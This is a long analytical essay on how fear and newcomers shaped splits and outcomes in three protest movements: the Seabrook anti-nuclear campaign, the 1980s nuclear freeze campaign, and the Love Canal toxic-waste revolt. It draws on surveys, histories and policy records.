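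Walsh did not think the grievance alone explained the mobilisation. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985) quotes his observation that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available". One local group, Three Mile Island Alert, had formed two years before the accident. Friends Journal describes how organisers of the Susquehanna Valley Alliance, a new group formed after the accident, worked from a basement office in a Quaker meeting house and recruited both activists and homeowners.

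*Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) used surveys, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four local organisations, and found different routes into protest. In two communities, people came together over a shared grievance and were less likely to join through friends. In the other two, which were larger, many activists had protested before and recruited through existing friendships. The groups still differed in ideology two years later.

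The accident therefore produced the mixture of frightened residents and experienced campaigners that, according to the newcomer account, should cause trouble. But the two groups were mostly in different organisations and different towns, and unlike the Clamshell's members, they did not have to agree on a single policy. This may have prevented some quarrels.

Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, doubt that a sudden grievance explains much about protest by itself. They counted protests in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands before and after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986. In the first weeks nobody could reliably say which of these countries had received the most radiation, yet only West Germany had a large surge in protests. Germans were already fighting a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, where 80,000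 people had demonstrated less than a month before the explosion. In the Netherlands, where the movement had largely collapsed, protest did not increase at all.

This is a slightly unfair test of Walsh's argument, because people who have fled their homes have a more direct grievance than people who hear about radiation on the news. But it suggests that fear strengthens already active movements more than it creates new ones. The German surge included both mass demonstrations and the sabotage of electricity pylons, so a frightening event can make moderate and radical methods more common at the same time.

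### What the accident did to the Clamshell

The Alliance gained little from the accident, and most of the people the accident had alarmed did not turn to the Alliance. Its "Turning Tide" rally in June 1979 attracted several hundred people and left it deeply in debt, while a later rally in New York City drew more than 200,000.

The Three Mile Island accident may have hastened the Clamshell Alliance's split. NH Radical History places the militants' call for a new occupation after the meltdown, and they may have felt the public was now on their side. But they had been arguing for fence-cutting since before the 1978 rally, and Downey's detailed account of the split never mentions the accident.

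About 3,000 people joined the Coalition's first occupation attempt, in October 1979. Police drove them back with water cannons, tear gas and clubs. Many first-time protesters were so shocked that they wanted to return to civil disobedience, and they pulled the radical wing towards more moderate methods. In January 1980 the Clamshell tried to end the split by agreeing to support any protest that avoided "violence against people", as The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics* reported. The Coalition tried again that May with 1,800 people, but 900 police officers easily kept them out. Downey writes that both organisations had disbanded by the end of 1981, although some New Hampshire members went on protesting as the Clamshell through the 1980s.

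The Coalition seems to have had a negative radical flank effect. Its willingness to destroy property alienated more moderate groups, and NH Radical History concedes that the public now viewed the state more favourably than the demonstrators. Nobody appears to have repeated Katz and Hunt's survey after the clashes, so the size of the damage is unknown.

### Debt, demand and delay

In response to the accident, regulators temporarily stopped licensing new reactors. They also began to require an evacuation plan before a plant could operate, which gave Seabrook's opponents a new argument because of the crowded beaches nearby. The builders finished the first reactor in 1986, but it did not start running until 1990 (Piazza and Perretti, 2019). By then the utility had cancelled the second reactor and gone bankrupt. Opponents had hoped that Michael Dukakis, who was against the plant, would win the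 presidency in 1988, but he lost to George H. W. Bush, and the plant soon received its operating licence.

The protesters deserve only part of the credit for the cancellation, because New England may not have needed the electricity. In 1980 the region's utilities forecast that even without Seabrook they would have 44% more capacity than they needed in 1985–86, and almost 30% more in 1991. The company replied that these figures included other plants that might never open, and that Seabrook would pay for itself in saved oil by the end of the 1980s if it opened on schedule, which it did not.

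Interest also added to Seabrook's cost, because a utility borrows to build a reactor and sells no electricity from it until it runs. New Hampshire prohibited the company from charging customers for unfinished construction, so the company had to carry the debt for longer. At an illustrative rate of 10%, every $1 billion of debt grows to $1.46 billion over four years (1.1⁴), roughly the time that the completed reactor stood idle. The effects of opposition and high interest rates on Seabrook's cost therefore partly overlap, since each year that opponents delayed the licence added more interest when rates were high.

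Protests can also be a result of the industry's setbacks rather than their cause. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that the industry was in financial trouble by the early 1970s, and that the heavy-handed political defence of it provoked the protests. In a study of American protests from 1960 to 1995, Piazza and Perretti found that protest increased after a company cancelled a reactor, apparently because the victory encouraged activists. Simply counting protests around cancelled plants would therefore overestimate what they had achieved.

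The Keystone Alliance, a similar group near Philadelphia, delayed reactor construction. But The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Nuclear Power* lists six reactors in and around the region that had opened by 1990, despite the protests and the accident at Three Mile Island.

Clamshell veterans argue in the Alliance's *Clam Media* that the Three Mile Island accident would have received far less attention if the occupations had not already made nuclear power a public issue. They have an interest in saying so, but the German reaction to Chernobyl gives the claim some support.

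The Alliance probably influenced policy most directly by campaigning against making customers pay for unfinished reactors. Hugh Gallen, who won the governorship largely by opposing the rate increases, signed a law banning the practice. The ban probably did the utility more harm than protesters did by cutting fences.

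## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1980 to 1987

While the Clamshell Alliance was falling apart, a much larger American campaign was forming to get the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. In June 1982, its supporters held what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. AI activists borrowed the freeze campaign's name and history in 2026. The campaign also divided over its aims, but the division did much less damage than the one at Seabrook.

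### A demand addressed to both sides

In 1979 pacifist groups such as the Fellowship of Reconciliation were calling on the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, told a meeting of activists that they should ask both countries to stop. If the activists did, she said, the great majority of Americans "would completely agree with you", as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. That December she began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which she published in 1980.

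The Call proposed that the two countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of missiles and new aircraft built mainly to carry them. Both sides could keep what they already had, and cuts would come later. Forsberg described the freeze as a first step that each side could verify, and argued that it would preserve the existing balance between them.

The freeze proposal suited people who were frightened of nuclear war but new to the subject. They could support it without understanding missile accuracy, becoming pacifists or seeming to favour the Soviet Union. Seeming to favour the Soviet Union had been SANE's great difficulty in 1960. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, thinks that addressing the demand to Moscow as well as Washington deflected accusations that the campaign was communist-inspired. In the autumn of 1980, voters in western Massachusetts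 approved the freeze by large margins in districts that also voted for Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up.

Forsberg was right about public opinion. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, reports that 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. They did not support a one-sided freeze.

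There was no accident like Three Mile Island, so it is harder to say what made the danger feel personal. Meyer lists several things that can draw the public into nuclear policy, including crisis relocation drills, which rehearsed evacuating cities before an attack, and the failure of the SALT II arms control treaty. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, also told Congress that the country needed to be able to "prevail" in a nuclear conflict, which was alarming to anyone who doubted that either side could.

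In polls, the share of Americans who rated their own chance of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in 1983. But it had been rising for decades, so it does not explain why a mass movement appeared in 1980. Most people also said they seldom worried about nuclear war. In Pittsburgh, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and did nothing about it. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who has similar odds, rarely thinks about it and carries on as before. Evidently, people could believe they would probably die in a nuclear war without feeling threatened by it.

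### One demand or many

In 1981 activists formed the June 12 Coalition to organise a demonstration during the United Nations' special session on disarmament the following summer. They soon disagreed about what to demand. According to Kretschmer, the newer activists were mainly worried about nuclear weapons, and their allies wanted the freeze to be the only demand because they thought it gave the movement its best chance of a concrete victory. The older radical peace groups regarded the arms race as a symptom and thought a freeze would leave the other causes of war in place. They saw the session as a "golden opportunity" to connect nuclear weapons with other injustices. The groups also competed for control and credit.

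Pacifica Radio Archives records the march's official title as a call for a freeze and reduction of nuclear arms and for the transfer of military funds to "human needs". This suggests a compromise in which the radicals got one additional demand rather than a long list. Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several of the member groups, still thought there were too many issues. He argued that a coalition could include people with differing views on Cuba or abortion, but could not campaign effectively on all those issues at once.

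Communists took part openly in the 1982 Central Park rally. Michael Myerson, one of the organisers, recalls in *Forty Years Ago, a Million People Descended on New York's Central Park* (2022) that he led the US Peace Council at the Communist Party's request. In 1960, SANE had broken up its New York organisation over much weaker Communist ties.

On 12 June 1982, marchers walked from the United Nations to Central Park. The Michigan Daily (1982) gave estimates of 500,000 to 1 million people, and Pacifica puts the number at over a million. The War Resisters League and other groups planned sit-ins for the following Monday to block the entrances to the missions of the five nuclear powers, and they also demanded an end to intervention in the Third World (The Daily Tar Heel, 1982). Because the sit-ins had their own day, sponsors and demands, a family could march on Saturday without endorsing them.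 The Clamshell Alliance had tried and failed to settle on one plan that suited both kinds of protester.

Kretschmer concludes that the infighting did not reduce public support. The size of the crowd is good evidence for that, but Lacefield was worried about what the movement would achieve rather than about turnout.

This dispute fits the newcomer account better than anything at SANE or Seabrook does. A wave of recruits arrived with narrower aims than the established activists had, and the two sides argued about them. The newcomers were a moderating influence. *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U.S. Society* similarly describes the whole movement as so varied that the minimum its members could agree on was "inevitably moderate".

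Newcomers can also broaden a movement's demands. In 1977 established peace groups set up another coalition, the Mobilization for Survival, to concentrate on weapons and war. Many of the local activists who joined were more concerned about nuclear power stations. They became the majority, attracted most of the press coverage and persuaded the coalition to oppose all nuclear technology. The older groups complained that the newcomers had no coherent plan. In both coalitions the recruits shifted the agenda towards the concerns that had made them join, broadening it in 1977 and narrowing it in 1981.

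### Quarrels in Austin

The sociologist Robert Benford examined such quarrels more closely in a field study of disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, published in 1993. He sorted the activists' disputes into three types: those about what had caused the arms race, what would stop it, and how to persuade other people.

*The Role of Ideas* describes the first type in Austin. Some groups there wanted to talk about underlying causes, such as the power of the weapons industry, while others wanted to focus on the politicians and policies of the day. Forsberg's proposal that the pacifists ask both countries to stop, instead of one, is an example of the second type.

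A California referendum illustrates the third. Its organisers first asked voters to approve both a freeze and the diversion of money from nuclear weapons to human needs, the same pairing the New York marchers used. When polls showed it would lose, they rewrote it to cover only the freeze, and it passed. A slogan that kept a coalition together could therefore lose an election. Both sets of organisers were right about what their own task required, since a march depends on satisfying the groups that will bring people and a referendum on winning half the voters.

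According to Kretschmer, Benford found that the most radical and most moderate groups had the most conflict, both among their own members and with other groups, and that they eventually fell apart. This finding comes from one city, however, so generalising from it would be risky. These groups may also have attracted people who cared more about being right than about staying together.

Benford's categories offer only limited support for the idea that fear splits movements by shortening time horizons. People who argued about remedies might have been disagreeing about how much time was left. But people can argue about who is to blame, or which words would win over a stranger, at any level of fear, so shorter time horizons are not needed to explain those disputes.

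### Who acted, and who built shelters

Benford also found that activists had to convince people that the danger was severe, that it was urgent, that action could work, and that they ought to act. Stressing severity and urgency can undermine the belief that action could work, because someone who hears only about the crisis may conclude that it is hopeless. Psychologists were studying this problem at the time.

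In 1983 Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared people who campaigned against nuclear weapons with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. Both groups thought nuclear war fairly likely. According to Fiske's summary, the campaigners believed that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, and the survivalists believed the reverse. Campaigners held governments responsible for the risk and thought citizens had a duty to reduce it. Survivalists attributed the risk to historical forces and did not report much worry.

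This fits Witte's model and is the clearest evidence so far that people who take the same danger seriously can respond in opposite ways. But survivalists were not a wing of the freeze movement, and they never attended its meetings as a group or fought for control of its policy. The study therefore explains why some worried people stayed out of the movement better than why members quarrelled. It also compared people at only one point in time, so it cannot rule out that campaigning itself taught the campaigners that citizens could make a difference.

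Fiske found that activists differed little from other Americans in their opinions about nuclear weapons. They differed more in how often they thought about nuclear war (several minutes a day for activists) and in how confident they were that political action could prevent it. She argues that constantly thinking about an issue makes people's existing reactions to it more extreme. If so, frightening news could widen a division between activists inclined to lobby and those inclined to block doorways, without changing anyone's basic views, by making each group pursue its own tactic harder.

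### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). The broadcast provided something close to a test, because researchers knew the date in advance and could question people before and after.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving it lower and had less desire to survive it. They also felt less able to do anything about it, yet were more likely to say they intended to act against it, especially if they had watched the film. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, so the publicity seems to have had its own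 effect.

On a simple reading of Witte's model, people who felt more threatened and less confident should have denied the danger rather than planned to oppose it. Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis of fear appeals raised a similar doubt about the model. The drop in confidence is uncertain, because the earlier studies Fiske reviewed found no change in people's sense of political efficacy.

Little came of the intentions. People called a toll-free number and contacted anti-nuclear groups, but mainly to ask for information, and the White House and Congress received no flood of letters. Attention to nuclear war rose but faded within several weeks. Many studies found that opinions on arms control and defence spending had not changed. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and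 some after. They found no new anti-nuclear crusade and were surprised to find that people rallied around Reagan.

One reason may be that so many people already favoured a freeze that few were left to convert. Another is that the film showed what a nuclear war would be like but gave viewers nothing to do about it. Fiske advised campaigners to accompany every frightening message with an action that ordinary people could take and would expect to work.

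*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a smaller experiment at the University of Connecticut, found that arousing fear increased activism among women and reduced it among men. If that result is reliable, a frightening event might change a movement's makeup as well as its size.

None of these researchers followed members of the freeze campaign to see whether fear made them more radical or more quarrelsome. The film also came two years after the June 12 Coalition began arguing, so it cannot have caused that dispute. The studies suggest that a single frightening evening has a weak and short-lived effect on the general public, so it seems unlikely to split a movement.

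### What Congress did to the freeze

The campaign's organisers had planned to build support in towns and congressional districts before entering national politics, because they thought doing so too early would do more harm than good. In 1982 more than 11 million Americans voted for the freeze in non-binding state and local referendums, and members of Congress were soon introducing freeze resolutions without waiting for the organisers.

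The original resolution was 16 lines long and called for an immediate halt. Over fifteen months, amendments lengthened it to 152 lines and changed it to ask the president to decide "when and how" to adopt a freeze. Representative Leon Panetta told his colleagues that, whether they were hawks or doves, they could "interpret anything you want in this resolution". The House approved it in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected it.

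This process divided the campaign further, because moderates believed that only polite lobbying would keep elected officials listening. Moderates and radicals struggled for control, and Kretschmer reports that progress stalled and distrust grew. In this case, the prospect of influence divided activists more than fear did, because they had to decide how much of their demand to give up for votes.

Reagan opposed the freeze but borrowed some of its language. In his 1984 State of the Union address he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and before that year's election he had a cordial meeting with the Soviet foreign minister. He had also proposed a technical answer, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze. The system was meant to shoot down missiles in flight. It offered protection to people who expected to die in a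 nuclear war, without requiring them to trust the Soviet Union. It is hard to establish whether the freeze campaign prompted the proposal.

All the main Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, and campaigners formed a committee, Freeze Voter, that organised thousands of volunteers. Reagan beat the Democratic nominee, Walter Mondale, by a wide margin. The freeze was far more popular than Mondale, so his defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of it. But the campaign had tied itself to the Democrats while Republicans held both the White House and the Senate. The political scientist Heaney finds that Democrats may respond more to anti-nuclear protest than Republicans.

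### Missiles and tests

Activists had more success with narrower targets. The government planned to build 200 MX missiles with ten warheads each and move them around an area of Utah and Nevada five times the size of Connecticut. For people who lived there, nuclear strategy became a threat to their homes. Ranchers, the Western Shoshone nation, environmentalists, a taxpayers' union and peace groups campaigned against the plan together, and the Mormon church also declared its opposition. They agreed on little else, and Cortright says they deliberately ignored their other differences. The campaign is one of the better examples of a nearby danger uniting people, although it also helped that the coalition had a single, specific demand.

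Opponents defeated the plan to base MX missiles in the desert, but the government still wanted the missiles. Lobbyists in Washington then spent years trying to cut the funding, and thousands of activists wrote to their representatives. They lost many of the votes, but by 1985 Congress had limited the missiles to 50, which meant 500 warheads instead of 2,000. Some members of Congress, including Al Gore, offered to support the missile if the White House took arms negotiations more seriously. Disarmament groups hated the bargain, but it made the administration's negotiating position more flexible.

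After the disappointing House resolution, some activists proposed a "quick freeze", which would begin by ending nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's tests in August 1985. The activists collected more than a million signatures in three months asking the United States to do the same. In August 1986 the House voted by 234 to 155 to cut off funds for tests above one kiloton, but the Senate did not agree.

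In the same year activists founded the American Peace Test to obstruct testing in person. Police arrested more than 13,000 people at the Nevada test site between 1985 and 1988. The impetus came from a state group inside the Freeze Campaign, and the campaign's director, Jane Gruenebaum, was among those arrested. The same people therefore used both moderate and radical methods, and the separate organisation looks more like a division of labour than a schism. The Freeze Campaign ended in 1987 by merging with SANE.

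### Absorbed or successful?

Meyer and Cortright draw different lessons from this history. Meyer thinks officials weakened both the freeze movement and the campaign against nuclear tests by appearing to deal with the problem. Arms control has helped them manage domestic opposition as well as the arms race. The freeze movement declined as Reagan's language softened, even though military spending was still rising and NATO was putting new missiles in Europe.

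Cortright replies that the movement changed its methods rather than disappearing. Marches became rarer after 1982, but SANE and similar groups reached their highest membership around 1986. The limits on the MX missile and the votes against nuclear testing came after the great march. He argues that activists missed these victories because they were looking for a freeze.

Meyer and Cortright disagree less than this suggests. Like Cortright, Meyer believes that movements win more than they notice, and he credits the freeze campaign with pushing Reagan back towards arms control, which gave Gorbachev room for reform. Cortright describes the House resolution as "practically devoid of meaning", which strongly supports Meyer's argument that the freeze was diluted. They still disagree about how concessions affect a movement. Meyer thinks they usually weaken its ability to mobilise, while Cortright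 thinks a movement can gain more than it loses by replacing marchers with lobbyists.

The evidence supports Cortright on the MX, where sustained lobbying won a measurable cut. It is weaker on testing, since Congress did not legislate a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Cortright was also SANE's director during these campaigns and has a stake in their reputation. His best argument about Reagan is that the president moderated his tone before Gorbachev took power in March 1985, so Gorbachev cannot have been the reason. An approaching election might have been, but a president who softens his tone because 70% of voters favour a freeze is responding at least partly to the movement's work.

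The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is harder to attribute. It eliminated the weapons that millions of Europeans had marched against, on both the Soviet and NATO sides, but Cortright accepts that negotiations were largely deadlocked until Gorbachev arrived. In 1987, the German Greens invited Cortright to a conference on the treaty. He found them glum because they had failed to keep the missiles out in 1983, and he had to tell them to celebrate.

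## Love Canal and the revolt against toxic waste, 1978 to 1994

People in Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, could smell the danger in their basements, whereas the freeze campaign had to interest people in a war that might never happen. Hooker Chemical had dumped about 20,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal there in the 1940s and early 1950s, covered it with earth and sold the land to the school board for a dollar. The board built a school on the site, and families moved in around it. After the blizzard of 1977, collapsing drums came to the surface and black sludge seeped into gardens and basements.

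Many residents worked in the chemical plants and had put up with the smell for years. Lois Gibbs, a housewife with two small children, recalls in the PBS documentary *Poisoned Ground* that to her it smelled like a good economy. In 1978 she read newspaper articles about the dump and began to suspect that it had caused her son's seizures, which had started while he was in kindergarten at the school. She wrote a petition to close the school and took it door to door.

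One neighbour, Patti Grenzy, was pregnant when Gibbs told her about the miscarriages and birth defects nearby. Grenzy had assumed such things happened to "the guy, you know, down the street". Luella Kenny read about the first evacuations that August and thought they didn't affect her, because she lived a block and a half away. Her young son died of a kidney disease that autumn. Kenny and her husband were scientists, and she refused to blame the chemicals until she had searched medical libraries and found articles linking the disease to chemical exposure.

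### A fence through the neighbourhood

On 2 August 1978 New York's health commissioner declared an emergency and told pregnant women and children under two to leave. At a furious public meeting, one mother asked whether she was supposed to let her three-year-old stay. Gibbs and her neighbours formed the Love Canal Homeowners Association two days later, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. President Carter declared a federal emergency on 7 August, and the state agreed to buy the homes of the 239 families in the two rings closest to the canal. About 700 families remained, and the state fenced off the empty houses from them.

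The fence gave homeowners different interests, because those inside it had obtained what everyone wanted. This could easily have broken up the association, but its vice-president, Debbie Cerrillo Curry, kept coming back to work in the office after she had moved away, although her husband couldn't understand why. The people left behind also shared the obvious argument that a chain-link fence doesn't stop chemicals.

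The Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022) reports that the association eventually represented more than 90% of the area's residents. That seems too high, because *Love Canal Chronology*, published by CHEJ, the organisation Gibbs later founded, lists about 500 member families. Officials eventually offered to move roughly 950 families, so the members were little more than half. Tenants probably account for much of the difference.

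About 250 families rented homes in Griffon Manor, a public housing development beside the canal. Many of the residents were Black. They had the same sludge and many of the same illnesses as the homeowners, but the association's main goal was that anyone who wanted to leave could sell their house at fair market value, which offered tenants nothing. Large families in Griffon Manor's three- and four-bedroom units could find nothing comparable in the city's other public housing, though homeowners thought tenants could simply move.

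At one public meeting, a tenant announced a separate meeting for renters, and people shouted, "Why don't you buy one?" Another tenant, Jannie Grant-Freeney, remembers homeowners asking the renters to stop complaining until the state had dealt with the homeowners. The tenants set up the Concerned Love Canal Renters Association, which Grist describes as less well remembered than the homeowners' group, and worked with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. One of their leaders, Agnes Jones, talked to reporters constantly, but her daughter Carol recalls watching the news night after night without seeing any of it. Carol thinks her mother and Gibbs represented different people and ended up competing on their behalf, and she doesn't believe that Gibbs wanted to forget anyone.

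The tenants had never belonged to the homeowners' association, so they did not split from it. Property and race explain the separation better than fear does, because both groups were frightened of the same chemicals at the same time. Thomson's *Toxic Residents* examines how white working-class residents claimed a healthy environment as a right of citizenship. Tenants could have claimed the same right, but a campaign about house prices largely left them out. The historian Blum, who wrote *Love Canal Revisited*, told The Revelator that the renters also saw their campaign as part of a struggle for equality.

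### Two officials and a deadline

Beverly Paigen, a scientist employed by the state, showed the homeowners how to survey families about their health. They marked the illnesses on a map with pins, which seemed to follow old streambeds. About 40 homes along a stream that had crossed the canal had at least 50 pins, while a similar number along a stream that had not crossed it had seven or eight. The women heard that state officials had called this "useless housewife data". The health department later found about twice the expected risk of miscarriages and birth defects. It then told pregnant women and children under two to leave the area outside the fence as well, including Griffon Manor. They had to return when the pregnancy ended or the child turned two.

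The homeowners' methods became more disruptive as officials turned them down. They picketed the clean-up site, and police arrested some of them. When the White House refused to buy their homes, they burned effigies of the Carter family. Their aim stayed limited, so they belong in the same corner of the grid as the Gallaudet students.

In May 1980 someone leaked a study that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had commissioned as evidence for a lawsuit against Hooker. The study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, but it had no control group. Officials rushed to Niagara Falls, borrowed the association's office and called in the participants one by one to hear their results, as Time's *The Neighborhood of Fear* reported. On 19 May an angry crowd gathered outside the office, and residents refused to let two EPA officials leave.

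The standoff lasted five or six hours. Teaching American History's *Love Canal* credits Gibbs with calming the crowd, while the PBS footage shows her organising people to block the doors and telling them not to be violent. She seems to have both organised the blockade and calmed the crowd. After the FBI warned her that it was coming in, she persuaded the crowd to release the officials and gave the White House until noon on Wednesday to declare a disaster. If it didn't, she said, the day's events would look like a "Sesame Street" picnic by comparison. She later admitted that she had no plan for what to do then. Carter declared an emergency that Wednesday, and the government offered to move about 700 families.

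Gibbs believes the detention and the protests worked because Carter was running for re-election, as she explains in Retro Report's *Toxic Waste in the Neighborhood*. In its announcement, the EPA (1980) cited the health studies and a request from the state's governor, Hugh Carey, and did not mention the detention. This omission is only weak evidence that the detention didn't matter, since no government wants to be seen rewarding hostage-taking. The EPA also conceded that it would ordinarily have waited for confirmed results before moving anyone, so something other than the strength of the evidence must have hurried the decision.

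The detention is only one possible cause of the evacuation. Allan Mazur, who wrote a book about Love Canal, says the EPA was in a panic about the leak before its officials reached Niagara Falls. The leak therefore helped to cause both the detention and the evacuation, which makes it hard to tell how much the detention contributed to the evacuation. Moderates were also applying pressure. On the day of the detention, a local church coalition sent Carter the Ecumenical Task Force's *Telegram to President Jimmy Carter* (1980), which asked for the same declaration. The journalist Keith O'Brien sees in the White House memos a sense that the residents had suffered long enough. The leaked study would probably have forced some response that spring, and the detention probably explains why it came within two days.

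The homeowners had also won less than Gibbs's later account implies. The May order paid only for temporary housing, and she told Time that it was "not what we want". In October, a month before the election, Carter came to Love Canal to announce further funding.

That October the Panel to Review Scientific Studies (1980), a group of doctors appointed by Carey, called the study that had prompted these events "a paradigm of administrative ineptitude". The panel found no acute illness caused by the waste, and concluded that researchers had neither established nor ruled out chronic effects. A later comparison by Bender and Preston did not support the study's finding of chromosome damage. Some later studies have found more birth defects and more cases of certain cancers among former residents, but nobody has established a direct link to the canal.

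The panel also blamed officials for some of the fear. In 1978 the health department had published a report calling Love Canal a "public health time bomb". State law required a finding of "great and imminent peril" before the commissioner could use his emergency powers. The state also needed strong language to qualify for federal money, but residents then had to live with that language for two years.

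### How much exposure is acceptable?

In 1981 Gibbs founded the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, now called CHEJ, to advise other neighbourhoods. Szasz (1994) traces how official debate and television coverage helped a movement of thousands of neighbourhood groups form. Most of their members had never belonged to an environmental organisation, so the groups created a second movement alongside the existing environmental one rather than splitting it. These members were organising against dumps and incinerators near their homes, much as residents now organise against nearby AI data centres.

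In 1990 the Los Angeles Times article *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* contrasted national organisations such as the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), whose professional staff lobbied Congress and filed lawsuits, with local groups that confronted polluters through petitions, rallies and sit-ins. The local groups also negotiated with industry, so the difference between the two movements was partly one of emphasis.

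They disagreed more deeply about what counts as safe. National organisations generally worked within a system in which regulators set limits on people's exposure to each chemical. Suppose a limit allows one extra cancer for every 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. In a neighbourhood of 2,500 people, that means 0.025 expected cases, which a regulator could reasonably call negligible. But officials had identified 88 chemicals at Love Canal and suspected 11 of causing cancer. If all 11 were at their limits and the risks simply added up, there would be 0.275 expected cases, or roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one case in the neighbourhood. Nobody knew whether the risks added up. Even Carey's panel, which had little sympathy for the residents' research, accepted that no rules existed for a mixture of so many chemicals.

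A national lobbyist could regard a 90% cut in exposure as a triumph, but a family beside the dump still had the other 10% at home and had never consented to any of it. The toxicologist Stephen Lester, who advised the homeowners, recalls officials explaining that a given level of benzene put people at risk of illness but did not mean they would become ill. The explanation was accurate, but it didn't help parents decide whether to stay.

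Waste has to go somewhere, so when one neighbourhood wins its demand for zero exposure, the waste may end up in another. Applying that demand to every neighbourhood means calling for an end to producing the waste, which is a much broader aim than moving 700 families. This gave people who had started with a limited demand a reason to become more radical once they began to work with other neighbourhoods.

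### The hamburger box

McDonald's sold its hamburgers in polystyrene foam boxes. In August 1987 a local group, Vermonters Organized for Cleanup, began a campaign against the boxes, according to McSpotlight's *The McToxics Victory*. Gibbs's Clearinghouse soon took over coordinating the campaign. Activists picketed restaurants and fought for local bans on foam, and schoolchildren asked for their sandwiches in paper.

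EDF approached McDonald's in 1989, and the two set up a joint task force on waste. On 1 November 1990, after three months of joint work, McDonald's announced that it would phase out the boxes. In the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*, an executive credited EDF's staff with keeping up the pressure to look for alternatives. Grassroots campaigners were furious that EDF got the credit. *McDonald's Caves In to Pressure From Kids*, in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, called the New York Times "entirely misinformed" for giving it to EDF. Lipsett, who had been a researcher at the Clearinghouse during the campaign, complained in *Witness statement* that EDF's director, Fred Krupp, was "all too willing" to take it.

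Both sides were probably right about their own part. Campaigners had picketed McDonald's for about two years before EDF contacted the company, and local bans threatened it with different packaging rules in different towns. The campaigners gave McDonald's a reason to change, and EDF gave it a respectable partner and some technical help. This looks like a positive radical flank effect, but nobody knows what McDonald's would have done without the pickets.

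The campaigners got the paper wrapping they had asked for, so the dispute was no longer about acceptable exposure. They objected to an outsider settling with the company and taking the credit, which a small organisation needs to attract members and money. But the partnership went well beyond the foam packaging that their pickets had concentrated on. In *McDonald's & Environmental Defense Fund Mark 10th Anniversary Of Landmark Alliance*, the partners reported eliminating 150,000 tons of packaging in ten years by redesigning straws, napkins, cups and many other items.

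### A letter to the Group of Ten

Eight months before the McDonald's announcement, the Southwest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, wrote to the ten largest national environmental organisations, known as the Group of Ten. About 100 activists, clergy, academics and others signed the letter, including Penny Newman, who worked with Gibbs's Clearinghouse. Krupp received a copy.

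The signatories accused the organisations of having racist and exclusionary histories and too few people of colour on their boards and executive staffs. They objected to donations from companies such as Dow, Exxon and Waste Management, arguing that groups accountable to polluters would pursue "a corporate strategy". They demanded that the organisations stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days and not return until leaders from those communities made up 35 to 40% of the organisations' staff.

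Much of the letter was about land and jobs rather than toxic pollution. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument in New Mexico that took in 13,000 acres of the Acoma people's ancestral land. Other conservation groups opposed sheep grazing by a successful Chicano business in one of the poorest parts of the country. The signatories also complained that environmentalists were eliminating hazards "at any cost" by closing the industries that employed people of colour. This was nearly the opposite of the homeowners' complaint about standards. The signatories wanted a say in decisions about both land and industry.

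*Letter of intent*, a later defence in High Country News, argues that the signatories were inviting environmentalists to join a broader struggle for justice, and were never asking for inclusion in the environmental movement. The hiring demand makes that hard to accept entirely. The national organisations did respond by recruiting more people of colour, but slowly. A staff member at one parks group told High Country News that the diversity of its Washington staff had risen by 8 or 9% in 2004–05, with less progress in its regional offices.

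Meanwhile, the activists built their own organisations. In October 1991, 650 leaders from more than 300 community groups met in Washington for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. The movement called its cause environmental justice, and AlterNet's *Greens Get Real* (2000) reported that most of its activists saw their work as only distantly related to mainstream environmentalism.

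### Three changes in the law

In December 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, which created a $1.6 billion fund to clean up abandoned waste sites and made polluters liable for the cost. ACOEL (2021), an association of environmental lawyers, calls Love Canal the impetus for the law, and the government eventually used it against Hooker. But the EPA had drafted a bill before the detention, and its staff had told a congressional aide that the bill needed support from beyond western New York. A fire among 4,000 waste drums in Minnesota helped build that support.

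The residents therefore greatly influenced a law they had not set out to win. Gibbs says she was thinking about survival, not building a movement. The sociologist Adeline Levine, who wrote an early book on Love Canal, told Retro Report that Gibbs quickly learned how much the association needed the media to be its voice. Television let a few hundred families influence Congress without a lobbyist. It also made them dependent on what interested reporters, which put residents like Agnes Jones at a disadvantage.

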